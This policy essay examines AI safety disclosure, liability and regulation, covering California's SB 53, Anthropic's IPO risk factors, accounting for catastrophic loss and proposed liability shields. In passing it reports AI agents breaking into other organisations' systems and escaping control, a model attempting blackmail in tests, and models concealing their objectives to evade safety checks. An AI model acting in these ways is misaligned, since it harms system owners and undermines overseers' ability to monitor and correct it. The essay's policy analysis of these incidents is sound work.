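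It would be sensible for developers to publish which dangers they tested for, the threshold they used, whether the model crossed it, what safeguards followed and who checked. They would share prompts, laboratory protocols and unrepaired software flaws only with officials and approved evaluators. When an agent breaks into someone's system, the developer should tell the owner first and the public after the repair. In September, Australian officials worried that OpenAI would announce the Medicare breach before they were ready.

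SB 53 allows a developer to remove material from its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe what kind of material it has removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. But it does not have to give that version to the state or ask anyone to approve the cuts.

Chemical law is stricter about secrecy. A company that wants to keep a chemical's identity secret under the 1986 Act must send the EPA the full report and justify its claim. The EPA can reject the claim and fine a company for making a frivolous one. AI law could adopt this rule with little change, because the rule requires only an identifiable developer and an agency that can keep secrets.

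### What the disclosure rules miss

Every list of hazards leaves something out. A fertiliser depot in West, Texas, filed a Risk Management Plan whose worst case was a leak of ammonia gas. The depot did not have to include ammonium nitrate in the plan because the chemical was not on the EPA's list. In April 2013, ammonium nitrate stored there exploded and killed 15 people.

SB 53 also defines catastrophic risk by a closed list: weapons, unsupervised cyberattacks and crimes, and escape from control. The harm must come from a single incident, so thousands of separate injuries from the same flaw in AI-written software would not count. The patient hurt by an infusion pump in 2040 would not appear in an incident report either, because one injury from a coding error is neither a catastrophe nor, in any ordinary sense, a loss of control. A general duty to report any serious hazard the developer has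 found, whether or not the law lists it, would help, but it could not reveal dangers that nobody has looked for.

Retired models get little attention. California's definition of catastrophic risk includes storage, so a developer should consider the old weights it keeps. But the state requires no report when a developer withdraws a model, and the theft of the model's weights is not a critical safety incident until somebody is hurt. That may be years later, when the state has lost its best chance to warn anyone. The EU's code is better because it treats the theft of weights as a reportable breach even if nobody is hurt.

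Harm abroad has already occurred more than once. Mission Local cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website in May, an incident the company had not disclosed. California's law names the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies as possible recipients of an incident report, but does not mention foreign governments. A short amendment could require the developer to notify the affected country's cybersecurity agency as well. That requirement would have kept the notice to Australia from going to an inbox for public tips.

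The most serious gap is that regulators mostly have to take the developer's word. SB 53 relies much more on trusting developers than on checking their claims. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends the law's basic approach, in which the state trusts companies to design their own precautions and publish the evidence because they hold most of the expertise, while government bodies check their claims. The report accepts that California still has to strengthen its system for evaluating models.

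Developers can also limit voluntary investigations. Mission Local reports that OpenAI confined METR and Redwood to the period from 26 June to 13 July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The investigators agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked or how it had responded. Their account of the agents' behaviour is valuable, but readers cannot determine from it whether the managers were careless.

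Illinois is the first state to require an annual independent audit, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a shift from transparency to verification. The audits test whether the developer has complied with the law, so an auditor could confirm that a company had fully followed a weak framework. An auditor could still discover that a developer had left known incidents out of its reports, which no other American rule is well suited to detect.

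Another weakness is that companies write the rules they must follow. SB 53 penalises large developers for breaking their own frameworks, which gives them a reason to promise less. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), an advocacy paper, concludes that "mere transparency is insufficient". The drinking water study suggests that this is too sweeping, since publication alone improved suppliers' conduct, although those suppliers were reporting against fixed legal limits, which frontier developers do not have.

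### Enforcement by December 2026

California does not appear to have announced any penalty under SB 53 in the law's first eleven months. The attorney general's lawsuit over the Hugging Face break-in relies on much older law. New York and Illinois cannot yet enforce their laws. The European Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models in August 2026, and no fine has become public.

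In February, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first public accusation, alleging that OpenAI had released a coding model without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI replied that those safeguards applied only to models that combined strong hacking ability with long-range autonomy, which this one lacked. A company that writes its own rules can often give an answer like this.

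California's Office of Emergency Services must begin publishing a yearly summary of critical safety incidents on 1 January 2027. It will combine the reports and remove the companies' names. The first summary could leave out the Hugging Face break-in, the best-known AI incident of 2026, if the office still holds that it fell below the threshold.

The law may change quickly. OpenAI's leaders, who opposed SB 1047, have called for SB 53 to be strengthened, according to Mission Local. Varona (2026) reports in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* that on 18 November California published recommendations for safety and security standards, ongoing oversight of developers, and state powers in an emergency. Australia's government plans its own AI safety legislation for 2027, and the Medicare breach has strengthened its case.

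## What developers must tell investors

California lets frontier developers keep their summaries of internal risk from the public. But US securities law requires a developer that sells shares to the public to disclose the risks that matter to investors, and to compensate investors if it misstates those risks. Anthropic went public in November 2026, in the largest initial public offering (IPO) on record.

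### Material facts and risk factors

Before an IPO, a company files a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Most of it is a prospectus for buyers. The SEC reviews the statement but does not vouch for it. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that the SEC has not ruled on the prospectus's accuracy and that claiming otherwise is a crime.

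A company's disclosure duties depend mainly on materiality. Under *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976) and *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. For an event that may never happen, courts weigh both how likely it is and how large it would be.

Suppose a developer's shares are worth $1.5 trillion, and there is a 0.1 per cent chance each year of a catastrophe that makes them worthless. Shareholders' expected loss is $1.5 billion a year, or 0.1 per cent of the company's value. Accountants often start from a rule of thumb that errors below 5 per cent are immaterial, but SEC staff warned in 1999 against relying on a percentage alone, and few lawyers would advise a company not to disclose a risk that could destroy it.

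SEC rules also require a section on risk factors, which are the material reasons why the investment is speculative or risky. The company should explain how each risk affects it in particular and must put any generic warnings at the end. If the section is longer than 15 pages, the company must add a summary of no more than two pages.

Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, buyers of a company's shares can sue it if its registration statement contains a material falsehood or omits a material fact that SEC rules require. They do not have to prove that the company was careless or meant to deceive them. They can also sue its directors and the banks that sold the shares, but those defendants can generally escape liability by proving that they investigated properly.

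Companies face less legal risk when they leave facts out of later annual reports. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), a company had not mentioned that a limit on sulphur in shipping fuel threatened part of its business. The Supreme Court held that investors cannot sue over pure silence under the SEC's general anti-fraud rule. It contrasted that rule with section 11, which does cover omitted facts.

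Investors must sue under Section 11 within three years of the offering, whatever they knew, so they could not use it if a hidden flaw in one of Anthropic's models came to light in 2030. They must also show that their shares came from the offering, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Slack v. Pirani* (2023). This is usually easy for early buyers, because companies tend to stop insiders from selling for about six months. But according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), employees other than the founders could sell up to 10 per cent of their holdings from the first day. Even early buyers on the exchange may therefore be unable to prove that their shares came from the offering.

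### Why an IPO gets no safe harbour

In 1995 Congress created a safe harbour for forward-looking statements, such as forecasts and plans. It protects a listed company if the company labels a statement as forward-looking and adds meaningful warnings about what could go wrong, or if investors cannot prove that the company knew the statement was false. Congress excluded IPOs, in which buyers have no record of earlier forecasts to judge the company by and sellers gain most from optimism.

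Anthropic can use this safe harbour for its annual reports but could not use it for its prospectus. For the prospectus, it could still rely on a similar protection that judges developed, the "bespeaks caution" doctrine. In 1993 a federal appeals court applied the doctrine to bonds for Donald Trump's Taj Mahal casino. The prospectus stated a belief that the casino would earn enough to pay its debts, but also gave specific reasons why it might not. The court dismissed the investors' suit, and added that vague or boilerplate warnings would not have been enough.

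Warning investors that something might happen doesn't excuse a company for hiding that it already has. In 2023 the federal appeals court that covers California let investors sue Facebook over its warning that outsiders might misuse its users' data, because Facebook allegedly knew when it gave the warning that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had already done so. The Supreme Court agreed to hear Facebook's appeal but dismissed it in 2024 without ruling on the issue.

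Anthropic's prospectus could raise the question of whether a company misleads investors by describing a problem it has already seen as a future risk. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans* reports that the company presents behaviour resembling blackmail as a danger from advanced future systems. Anthropic had reported in 2025 that Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail a fictional engineer in tests. Investors would find it hard to claim that the prospectus misled them, because Anthropic had published that result. Anthropic also cites real events elsewhere in the filing. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that these include a Chinese state-sponsored group's use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, against roughly 30 targets in 2025. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* adds that the company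 gives recent cybersecurity incidents as examples of what autonomous AI can do unintentionally.

### Anthropic's 93 pages of risks

Anthropic sent the SEC a confidential draft of its filing in June 2026 and published the filing on 26 October. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* explains that a company must publish its filing at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offering to investors. On 20 November Anthropic (2026) announced that the offering had closed. Investors had bought 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, for about $93.5 billion before fees. About $91.6 billion went to Anthropic and the rest to existing shareholders who sold some of their shares. Anthropic had also sold about $26 billion of shares privately to seven technology companies, including Google and Nvidia.

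Risk factors fill 93 of the 335 pages of Anthropic's IPO filing. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, the IPO scholar Jay Ritter points out that companies going public commonly list many risks. Anthropic also gives a less common warning, that advanced AI systems could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misuse them or let them act with a high degree of autonomy.

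Some of the warnings concern flaws that could pass from one model to the next. Anthropic's models write much of its code and do some of its safety research. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company's warning that misaligned behaviour in this work could introduce vulnerabilities "into the training of future models". CBS News reports that Anthropic expects such flaws to be hard to detect or repair. The company also concedes that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, so it may become less able to measure how well they are aligned.

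According to *Anthropic avertizează asupra riscului de a pierde controlul asupra inteligenței artificiale*, a Romanian article that relays TechCrunch, Anthropic admitted in an amended filing of 2 November that it had failed to foresee significant accelerations in its own progress and might fail again. It also stated that no current model had crossed its internal threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI development.

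Anthropic warns that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The National Law Review quotes a further warning that the company may be unable to buy some AI cover on reasonable terms, or at all, leaving it with "potentially significant uninsured losses".

These warnings appear to give no probability or dollar figure for a catastrophe, although Nolan reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has elsewhere put the chance of AI destroying humanity at between 10 and 25 per cent. Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, found that a September draft also did not disclose how much Anthropic spent on safety research. The company had said separately that safety took about 6 per cent of its research computing power in a sample week in July.

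Anthropic is far more precise about its commercial commitments. The Tech Portal reports that the company has committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, with $69.8 billion due within a year, and had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. Investors can work out from these figures how badly a fall in sales would hurt Anthropic, but not how badly an escaped agent would.

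The closest comparison is SpaceX, which owns xAI and went public in June. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that risk factors took up 38 of the more than 250 pages in SpaceX's prospectus. That is about half the proportion in Anthropic's, but page counts are a crude measure, since SpaceX also sells rocket launches and satellite internet. OpenAI has no public prospectus, and Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO* reports that it does not plan to go public until 2027.

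### When a possible loss enters the accounts

A prospectus also contains financial statements, which follow stricter rules. American companies must book a loss from an uncertain event, such as a lawsuit, when it is probable that they have already incurred a liability and they can reasonably estimate the amount. Accountants usually take "probable" to mean well above 50 per cent. If a company can estimate only a range, and no figure in it is better than another, it books the lowest. A loss that is reasonably possible but not probable goes in the notes to the accounts, with an estimate or a statement that the company cannot make one. If the chance of a loss is remote, the company usually does not have to mention it there.

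Anthropic's copyright settlement with authors is an example of a loss that meets both conditions. In 2025 the company agreed to pay about $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 for each of some 500,000 works, for having downloaded pirated books. The agreement made the payment probable and its amount calculable.

The developer in the earlier example, with its 0.1 per cent yearly chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, could not book the expected cost, because a one-in-1,000 chance is far from probable. Nobody can reasonably estimate the loss, since the $1 trillion is a guess. The developer also has no existing liability, because the accident has not happened. Until 1975 some insurers booked reserves for hurricanes that had not yet struck, but America's accounting standard-setter ended the practice because future hurricanes were not existing liabilities.

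Even Amodei's estimate of a 25 per cent chance would not change Anthropic's accounts. That probability is far more than remote but less than probable, and the estimate covers AI from any developer. It doesn't describe a liability that Anthropic has already incurred.

Accounts can therefore change suddenly. BP booked nothing for a blowout in the Gulf of Mexico until the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in April 2010, and then took a $32.2 billion charge in a single quarter. The eventual cost was about twice that.

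Estimating a liability can also force a company to record it on its balance sheet. In 1982 a study for Johns-Manville projected tens of thousands more asbestos claims, at a cost of about $2 billion. The company expected to have to record most of that, which would have wiped out its net worth of about $1.1 billion. This was one reason it filed for bankruptcy. To avoid a similar result, an AI developer might prefer not to commission a careful study of the harm its released models have already caused.

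By contrast, Anthropic had to book a loss because its value had risen. The Tech Portal reports a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, mainly from a non-cash charge on convertible notes, which are debt that can turn into shares. The notes became more valuable as the company did, and accountants could measure the increase.

### Closing costs on the balance sheet

Accounting rules are stricter for closure costs. A company with a legal duty to dismantle a reactor or restore a mine must record the cost as a liability when the duty arises, often decades before it pays.

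Suppose a new reactor will cost $400 million to dismantle in 40 years, and the company discounts future costs at 5 per cent a year. It records a liability of about $57 million ($400 million ÷ 1.05^40) and adds the same amount to the reactor's recorded value. It writes off that amount over the reactor's life, while the liability grows by 5 per cent a year until it reaches $400 million. A mine's liability also grows as the company digs up more land.

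To calculate the liability, the company weights each possible cost by its probability. If there is a 60 per cent chance that the work will cost $300 million and a 40 per cent chance that it will cost $550 million, the company uses the weighted average, $400 million. It can do so because it already has a duty to do the work and only the cost is uncertain. Recording the liability does not set any money aside, so regulators also require trusts and bonds.

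| Future cost | Is a liability probable? | Can the company estimate it? | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| A settlement the company has agreed to pay | Yes | Yes | Balance sheet |
| A lawsuit it has a 30 per cent chance of losing | No | Perhaps | Notes to the accounts |
| Dismantling a reactor, as the law requires | Yes | Yes, from engineering plans | Balance sheet |
| An AI catastrophe that has not happened | No | No | Risk factors |

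Retired AI models would not normally appear in this table. No American law specifically requires developers to guard or delete old weights, so they have no such duty to record. Anthropic's promise to preserve its models probably doesn't count as such a duty unless somebody could enforce it in court. The accounting rule also covers only tangible assets, such as reactors and buildings. If Congress required developers to pay for retiring their models, the standard-setter might have to extend the rule to weights.

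### Admission or shield

Anthropic made the warnings in its prospectus under the threat of section 11 liability, so they carry more weight than a blog post. Insurers can use them to decide what to exclude or inspect, and victims can cite them as evidence that the company foresaw a kind of harm. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) mentions a lawsuit by advocacy groups that accuses Anthropic and other developers of knowingly building models capable of catastrophic harm. A prospectus warning about catastrophic risk is useful to plaintiffs who have to prove what the company knew.

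Employees' public statements made it harder for Anthropic to disclose too little about AI's dangers in its filing. Wang and Soni report that Evan Hubinger, one of its safety researchers, put the chance that AI could kill humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. Before the filing appeared, the newsletter The State of AI observed that if Anthropic underplayed the danger, one of its own scientists would be on record contradicting it.

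Sceptics think the company warns of everything to protect itself. After reading the filing closely, thezvi found that it mentioned existential risk only briefly and played down the danger, and that much of the rest was boilerplate. This may matter because *The Benefits of Specific Risk-Factor Disclosures* (Hope, Hu and Lu, 2016), which studied other companies, found that investors reacted more strongly to risk factors that named particular people, places and amounts than to vague ones.

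Both views are partly right, because they concern different plaintiffs. The warnings protect Anthropic against shareholders, who bought after the company had told them of the danger, but not against a stranger whose servers its agents break into, who never agreed to take the risk. The stranger could use the warnings to show that Anthropic knew agents could get into other people's systems. To prove negligence, though, the stranger would still need evidence about a particular decision, such as OpenAI's decision to resume its tests in July.

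### Losses that investors do not bear

Under securities law, a catastrophe matters to the extent that shareholders could lose money. Harm that exceeds the company's value matters to a buyer of the shares only if it damages their other investments. For example, in a prospectus passage quoted by Boston 25 News, Anthropic describes a serious accident with any company's AI as a source of reputational damage, public backlash and regulation that could hurt its own business.

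Share prices are an even worse guide to the risk of extinction. As thezvi points out, Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically if AI killed everyone, so that risk gives even an investor who takes it seriously no financial reason to prefer one to the other, or to sell either.

The warnings did not deter buyers. Orders reached about six times the shares available, and the price closed the first day 17 per cent above the offer price, according to The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026). Chemical companies' shares fell in 1989 when the first Toxics Release Inventory figures came out. Those figures were new, whereas most of Anthropic's warnings repeated what its leaders had been saying for years.

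Only people who bought the shares can claim compensation under section 11. The most they could recover is the offering price, or about $93.5 billion for all the shares in Anthropic's IPO. Someone who paid $111.50 a share on the first morning and still held the shares at $40 could claim no more than $43 a share, because the loss is measured from the $83 offering price. If the company went bankrupt after a catastrophe, injured outsiders would be paid before these shareholders, whose claims rank below those of ordinary creditors in American bankruptcy law.

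Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against those of the people its conduct materially affects. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce that duty, so a patient injured by software that Claude had written could not bring such a case. In a listed company, the shareholders who sue must own at least 2 per cent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At the offering price, that threshold is about 24,000 shares.

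## When liability discourages disclosure, and proposals to trade one for the other

What a developer discloses to regulators or investors can later help someone sue it. California, for example, cited OpenAI's own count of its losses of control when it sued the company. Other developers may decide it is safer to count such incidents less carefully. Some legislators and companies have proposed protecting developers from certain lawsuits in return for more disclosure.

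### Why looking for a hazard can cost more than ignoring it

Ramakrishnan explains that if a developer tests a model and finds a danger, the results could help a victim prove that the model causes this kind of harm and that the company knew about it. Proof of knowledge can also expose the company to punitive damages. A developer that foresees this has less reason to run the test, investigate a worrying result or disclose it. Ramakrishnan thinks the problem is worse for AI than for cars or chemicals, because regulators can order carmakers and chemical companies to run tests or disclose hazards. Society also depends heavily on AI developers' own staff to understand the risks.

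Suppose a released coding model has a flaw that will cause $200 million of injuries. Without the developer's records, victims can prove their case only one time in ten, so the developer expects to pay $20 million. If it investigates and warns its customers, the injuries fall to $50 million, but victims can use its report to prove their case eight times in ten, so it expects to pay $40 million. The developer therefore has a financial incentive not to investigate, because preventing $150 million of harm would cost it an extra $20 million in expected damages, plus the cost of the work.

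Strict liability would only partly solve this, because victims would still have to show that the company's model caused the harm. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights. If the developer keeps the model on its own servers, its logs may link a cyberattack to the model, but if it publishes the weights, victims may never find out which model the attacker used. Strict liability and negligence therefore both reward publishing the weights, which is the riskier choice, but under negligence a jury could at least find that publishing them was careless.

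Ramakrishnan also worries about a developer that learns it has caused more harm than it can pay for. It may expect to go bankrupt when the lawsuits end, so a second accident would cost it little. Until then, it has a financial reason to take larger risks in the hope of earning enough to survive.

### The case that good records reduce liability

Kierans and colleagues argue that documenting good practice protects responsible developers. American courts ask what precautions were reasonable, so a company that follows a voluntary standard, such as the government's AI Risk Management Framework, can use its records as evidence of care. Kierans and colleagues cite research by Decker and Rauhut, who consulted judges, lawyers and insurers about nuclear security and concluded that thorough records of how an operator manages risk can significantly reduce its liability and make insurance and finance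 easier to get.

In the example, investigating would be cheaper for the developer if victims won fewer than four cases in ten. That could happen if juries saw the prompt warning as reasonable care. So the disagreement is partly about how juries would interpret the records. Records showing that a company found and fixed a hazard should help its defense. OpenAI's records from 5 July would help a plaintiff, because they show that staff had seen the agents misbehave before the tests resumed.

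The evidence for Kierans and colleagues' view comes mostly from industries where regulators require the records. Aircraft software developers, for example, must document each stage of their work under a standard called DO-178C. Kierans and colleagues say this has reduced uncertainty about liability without stifling innovation. But such evidence doesn't show that companies would keep equally candid records by choice. Kierans and colleagues also warn against formal compliance that hides problems, citing a study of Japanese nuclear governance before Fukushima that found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge.

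Medicine provides some evidence that voluntarily disclosing errors can reduce liability claims. The University of Michigan's hospitals began telling patients about medical errors and offering compensation when the hospital was at fault. *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (Kachalia and colleagues, 2010) found that new claims fell from about 7 to 4.5 per 100,000 patient encounters, and lawsuits from 2.1 to 0.75. Malpractice claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan, so the programme may not explain the whole decline. The finding may not carry over to AI, because hospital patients often know that something has gone wrong, whereas people harmed by a hidden flaw in a model may not.

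### Confidential reporting in aviation

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an ambiguous clearance for their approach to Washington. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made nearly the same mistake and survived. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached the TWA crew.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over in 1976 with the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send reports to NASA, whose analysts remove identifying details, add the reports to a public database and issue alerts about urgent hazards.

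The FAA may not use these reports to punish the people who send them. If it learns of a violation some other way, it can still record the violation, but it waives the fine or suspension if the person reported it within ten days. The violation must have been unintentional, and the person must not have broken the rules in the previous five years. These protections do not cover accidents or crimes, and an injured passenger can still sue.

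Denmark provides good evidence that people report more safety problems when the law protects them. A 2001 law required aviation staff to report such problems, kept the reports confidential and gave those who reported protection from punishment in most cases. Air traffic controllers filed 980 reports in the first year, up from 15 the year before, according to Nørbjerg's *The Creation of an Aviation Safety Reporting Culture in Danish Air Traffic Control* (2003). Reports of aircraft coming too close together rose from about 15 a year to between 40 and 50, which suggests that most such events had previously gone unreported. These figures do not measure how much safer flying became.

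Protecting companies is riskier, as the Southwest Airlines case shows. The FAA waives fines for airlines that report their own violations and stop them immediately. In March 2007 Southwest disclosed that it had missed mandatory checks for cracks on 46 aircraft. It then kept flying them, with an FAA supervisor's knowledge, for another 1,451 flights. After FAA inspectors took the matter to Congress, the agency proposed a $10.2 million fine, and Southwest settled for $7.5 million.

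A similar system for AI would protect engineers better than it would protect their employers. NASA can keep a pilot anonymous among hundreds of thousands, but there are so few frontier developers that even an anonymous account of the July attack would have identified OpenAI. The system could still collect reports of near misses from staff and warn other developers about a faulty sandbox, as United's warning could have helped TWA.

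### Rules that protect a report or a repair

The 2022 federal law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure protects the reports companies make to the government. Once its reporting rules take effect, plaintiffs will not be able to demand these reports or documents written solely to prepare them, or use either as evidence. They will still be able to demand the underlying records, such as server logs. The table applies this approach to the coding model example, using invented chances of proof.

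| What happens | Injuries | Chance victims prove their case | Developer's expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer ignores the flaw | $200 million | 10% | $20 million |
| It investigates, and victims can use its report | $50 million | 80% | $40 million |
| It investigates, and victims can use only its logs | $50 million | 30% | $15 million |
| It investigates, and victims can use neither | $50 million | 10% | $5 million |
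| It ignores the flaw, and courts double the damages | $200 million | 10% | $40 million |

Protecting only the report makes it cheaper for the developer to investigate the flaw than to ignore it, and leaves victims a reasonable chance of compensation. Protecting the logs too saves the developer another $10 million, all of it at the victims' expense.

The last row is based on Ramakrishnan's suggestion that legislatures could allow extra damages against a developer that did not take reasonable steps to find and disclose an incident. He also suggests similar penalties for developers that do not hire independent investigators, with personal liability for officers and directors after a catastrophe. He doubts these penalties would be enough, partly because a developer might be unable to pay them, and wants regulation that requires developers to investigate risks before anyone is harmed.

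American courts already have a rule that encourages repairs. If a shop fixes a broken step after a customer falls, Federal Rule of Evidence 407 generally bars the customer from using the repair to prove that the step was dangerous, so that the shop is not afraid to fix it. Similarly, Hugging Face could not use OpenAI's improved monitoring to prove that the earlier precautions were careless. But if OpenAI claimed that earlier detection had been impossible, a judge could let the jury hear about the improved monitoring.

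The rule has two gaps that matter for AI. Many federal courts do not apply it to a company's analysis of an accident, so OpenAI's August report might well be admissible. California's version does not cover strict product liability claims. The state's Supreme Court reasoned in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that a mass manufacturer would improve its product even without the rule's protection, to avoid further lawsuits.

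### What lawyers can keep secret

Legal privilege lets a company keep its confidential requests for legal advice, and the advice itself, out of court. A related rule protects documents prepared because the company expects a lawsuit. These protections encourage a company to tell its lawyers about a problem, but the facts themselves are not privileged. An engineer who told OpenAI's lawyers about a faulty sandbox would still have to answer a plaintiff's questions about it under oath.

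Companies sometimes try to bring a whole investigation under privilege by having lawyers run it. In 2020, a court ordered Capital One to hand over a security firm's report on a data breach because the bank would have needed a similar report even without a lawsuit. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) found that lawyers often discourage investigators from putting findings or recommendations in writing. At an AI developer, this could prevent engineers building a new sandbox from learning why the previous one failed.

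### Whistleblowers under SB 53

Whistleblower protection makes it harder for a company to benefit from staying silent, because its employees can report what it has not disclosed. California's SB 53 covers employees whose work includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish these employees for reporting concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a covered colleague with authority to investigate. It also may not use a contract or company policy to stop them from reporting.

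The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken SB 53, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. If the employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. An employee who wins can recover legal fees.

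Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns and send monthly updates to the person who made the report. Each quarter they must tell officers and directors about the reports and the company's response, except any officer or director whom the reporting employee has accused of wrongdoing. Like an auditor's report under the White House accord, the quarterly updates could give shareholders evidence that directors knew about a danger.

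SB 53's whistleblower protection is narrow. An engineer who maintains servers may not count as a covered employee, and an outside contractor does not. California's older whistleblower law covers all employees, but mainly when they suspect that someone has broken the law. SB 53 also does not protect an employee who warns the victim directly. If someone at OpenAI had telephoned Hugging Face on 10 July to say that agents were in its systems, this part of the law would not have protected the caller.

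### Bills that offer developers a shield

Aviation's immunity and the 2022 cyber law protect a report or the person who makes it, but victims can still sue. Three recent bills would have gone further by limiting victims' claims.

Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act in June 2025. It would apply when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses an AI tool to serve a client. The developer would be immune from civil liability for the tool's errors if it published a description of the model and its instructions, and told professionals about the tool's known limits and failures. A patient harmed by an AI tool's wrong dosage could still sue the doctor, but could sue a developer that had met these conditions only if an exception applied, such as recklessness or fraud.

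The developer would lose its immunity if it did not update its documents within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a new kind of failure. This condition is useful, but a developer that never looked for failures would have less to update. The bill would also neither help nor hinder a company such as Hugging Face, because the July agents were not helping a professional serve a client. The bill appears to have made little progress and, like the AI LEAD Act, will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it first.

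The Illinois bill SB 3444 concerned much larger accidents. In April 2026, the German technology publication t3n (2026) relayed a Wired report that OpenAI supported the bill. According to Wired, the bill covered harm that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or caused at least $1 billion of property damage. A developer would not be liable for such harm if it had published safety and transparency reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

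Under the bill, a developer could have been liable if its carelessness killed 60 people but could have escaped liability if it killed 160. Liability already deters too little when damages exceed what a company can pay, and the bill would have weakened that deterrence further for those accidents. The bill does not appear to have passed, and Illinois instead enacted the audit requirement in SB 315. Amodei wrote in June that Anthropic had supported SB 315 and that it was now time to go beyond transparency to binding regulation.

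California's SB 813, as state senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, would have given certified developers a defence against claims for injury or property damage. Private organisations approved by the attorney general would have certified them. Legislators amended the bill repeatedly before it was signed in 2026, and it is unclear whether any of this protection survived. Even without a statutory defence, a jury might treat a certificate as evidence of reasonable care.

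Certification is useful only if the certifier is reliable. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues studied pollution audits in Gujarat, India, where factories chose and paid their own auditors. The auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants broke the limit for particulate pollution, but independent checks found that 59 per cent did. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their work. These auditors were much more accurate, and the plants they audited cut their pollution.

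### A federal duty of care

Proposals in Congress would give up state rules, rather than victims' claims, in exchange for a national standard. An early proposal in 2025 would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years, later reduced to five, and offered almost nothing in return. According to LawAI's *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws*, the proposal's sponsors added an exception for generally applicable laws, which would normally include negligence law. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposal.

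In September 2026, Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a stronger proposal. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that developers would have a duty to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of some unsafe models, and developers could challenge its decision in federal court. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) adds that the commerce secretary could demand proof of reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test products. The bill would also stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks.

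Government auditors would improve on state laws that mostly rely on developers' own accounts. But a federal law that overrides state rules can also block lawsuits, depending on its wording. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a patient whose catheter burst during a heart procedure could not sue under state law for negligence or strict liability, because federal regulators had approved the device and federal law barred states from adding different requirements. But in *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984), the Court allowed punitive damages under state law for plutonium contamination, even though the federal government regulates nuclear safety.

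Congress would also have to decide what happens when a developer lies to the regulator. In *Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001), the Supreme Court held that patients could not sue a consultant under state law for allegedly deceiving regulators to get a medical device cleared, because punishing the deception was the agency's job. If an AI law followed that model, a victim might have no claim based on false safety evidence unless Congress expressly allowed one.

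### Anthropic's draft bill

Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had shared with members of Congress and reported on it in October 2026. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) says the bill would require developers to test models for serious risks, publish safety plans and report major incidents to the Commerce Department. Outside evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk to the department. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, developers could pay these evaluators directly, as long as the payment did not depend on the results.

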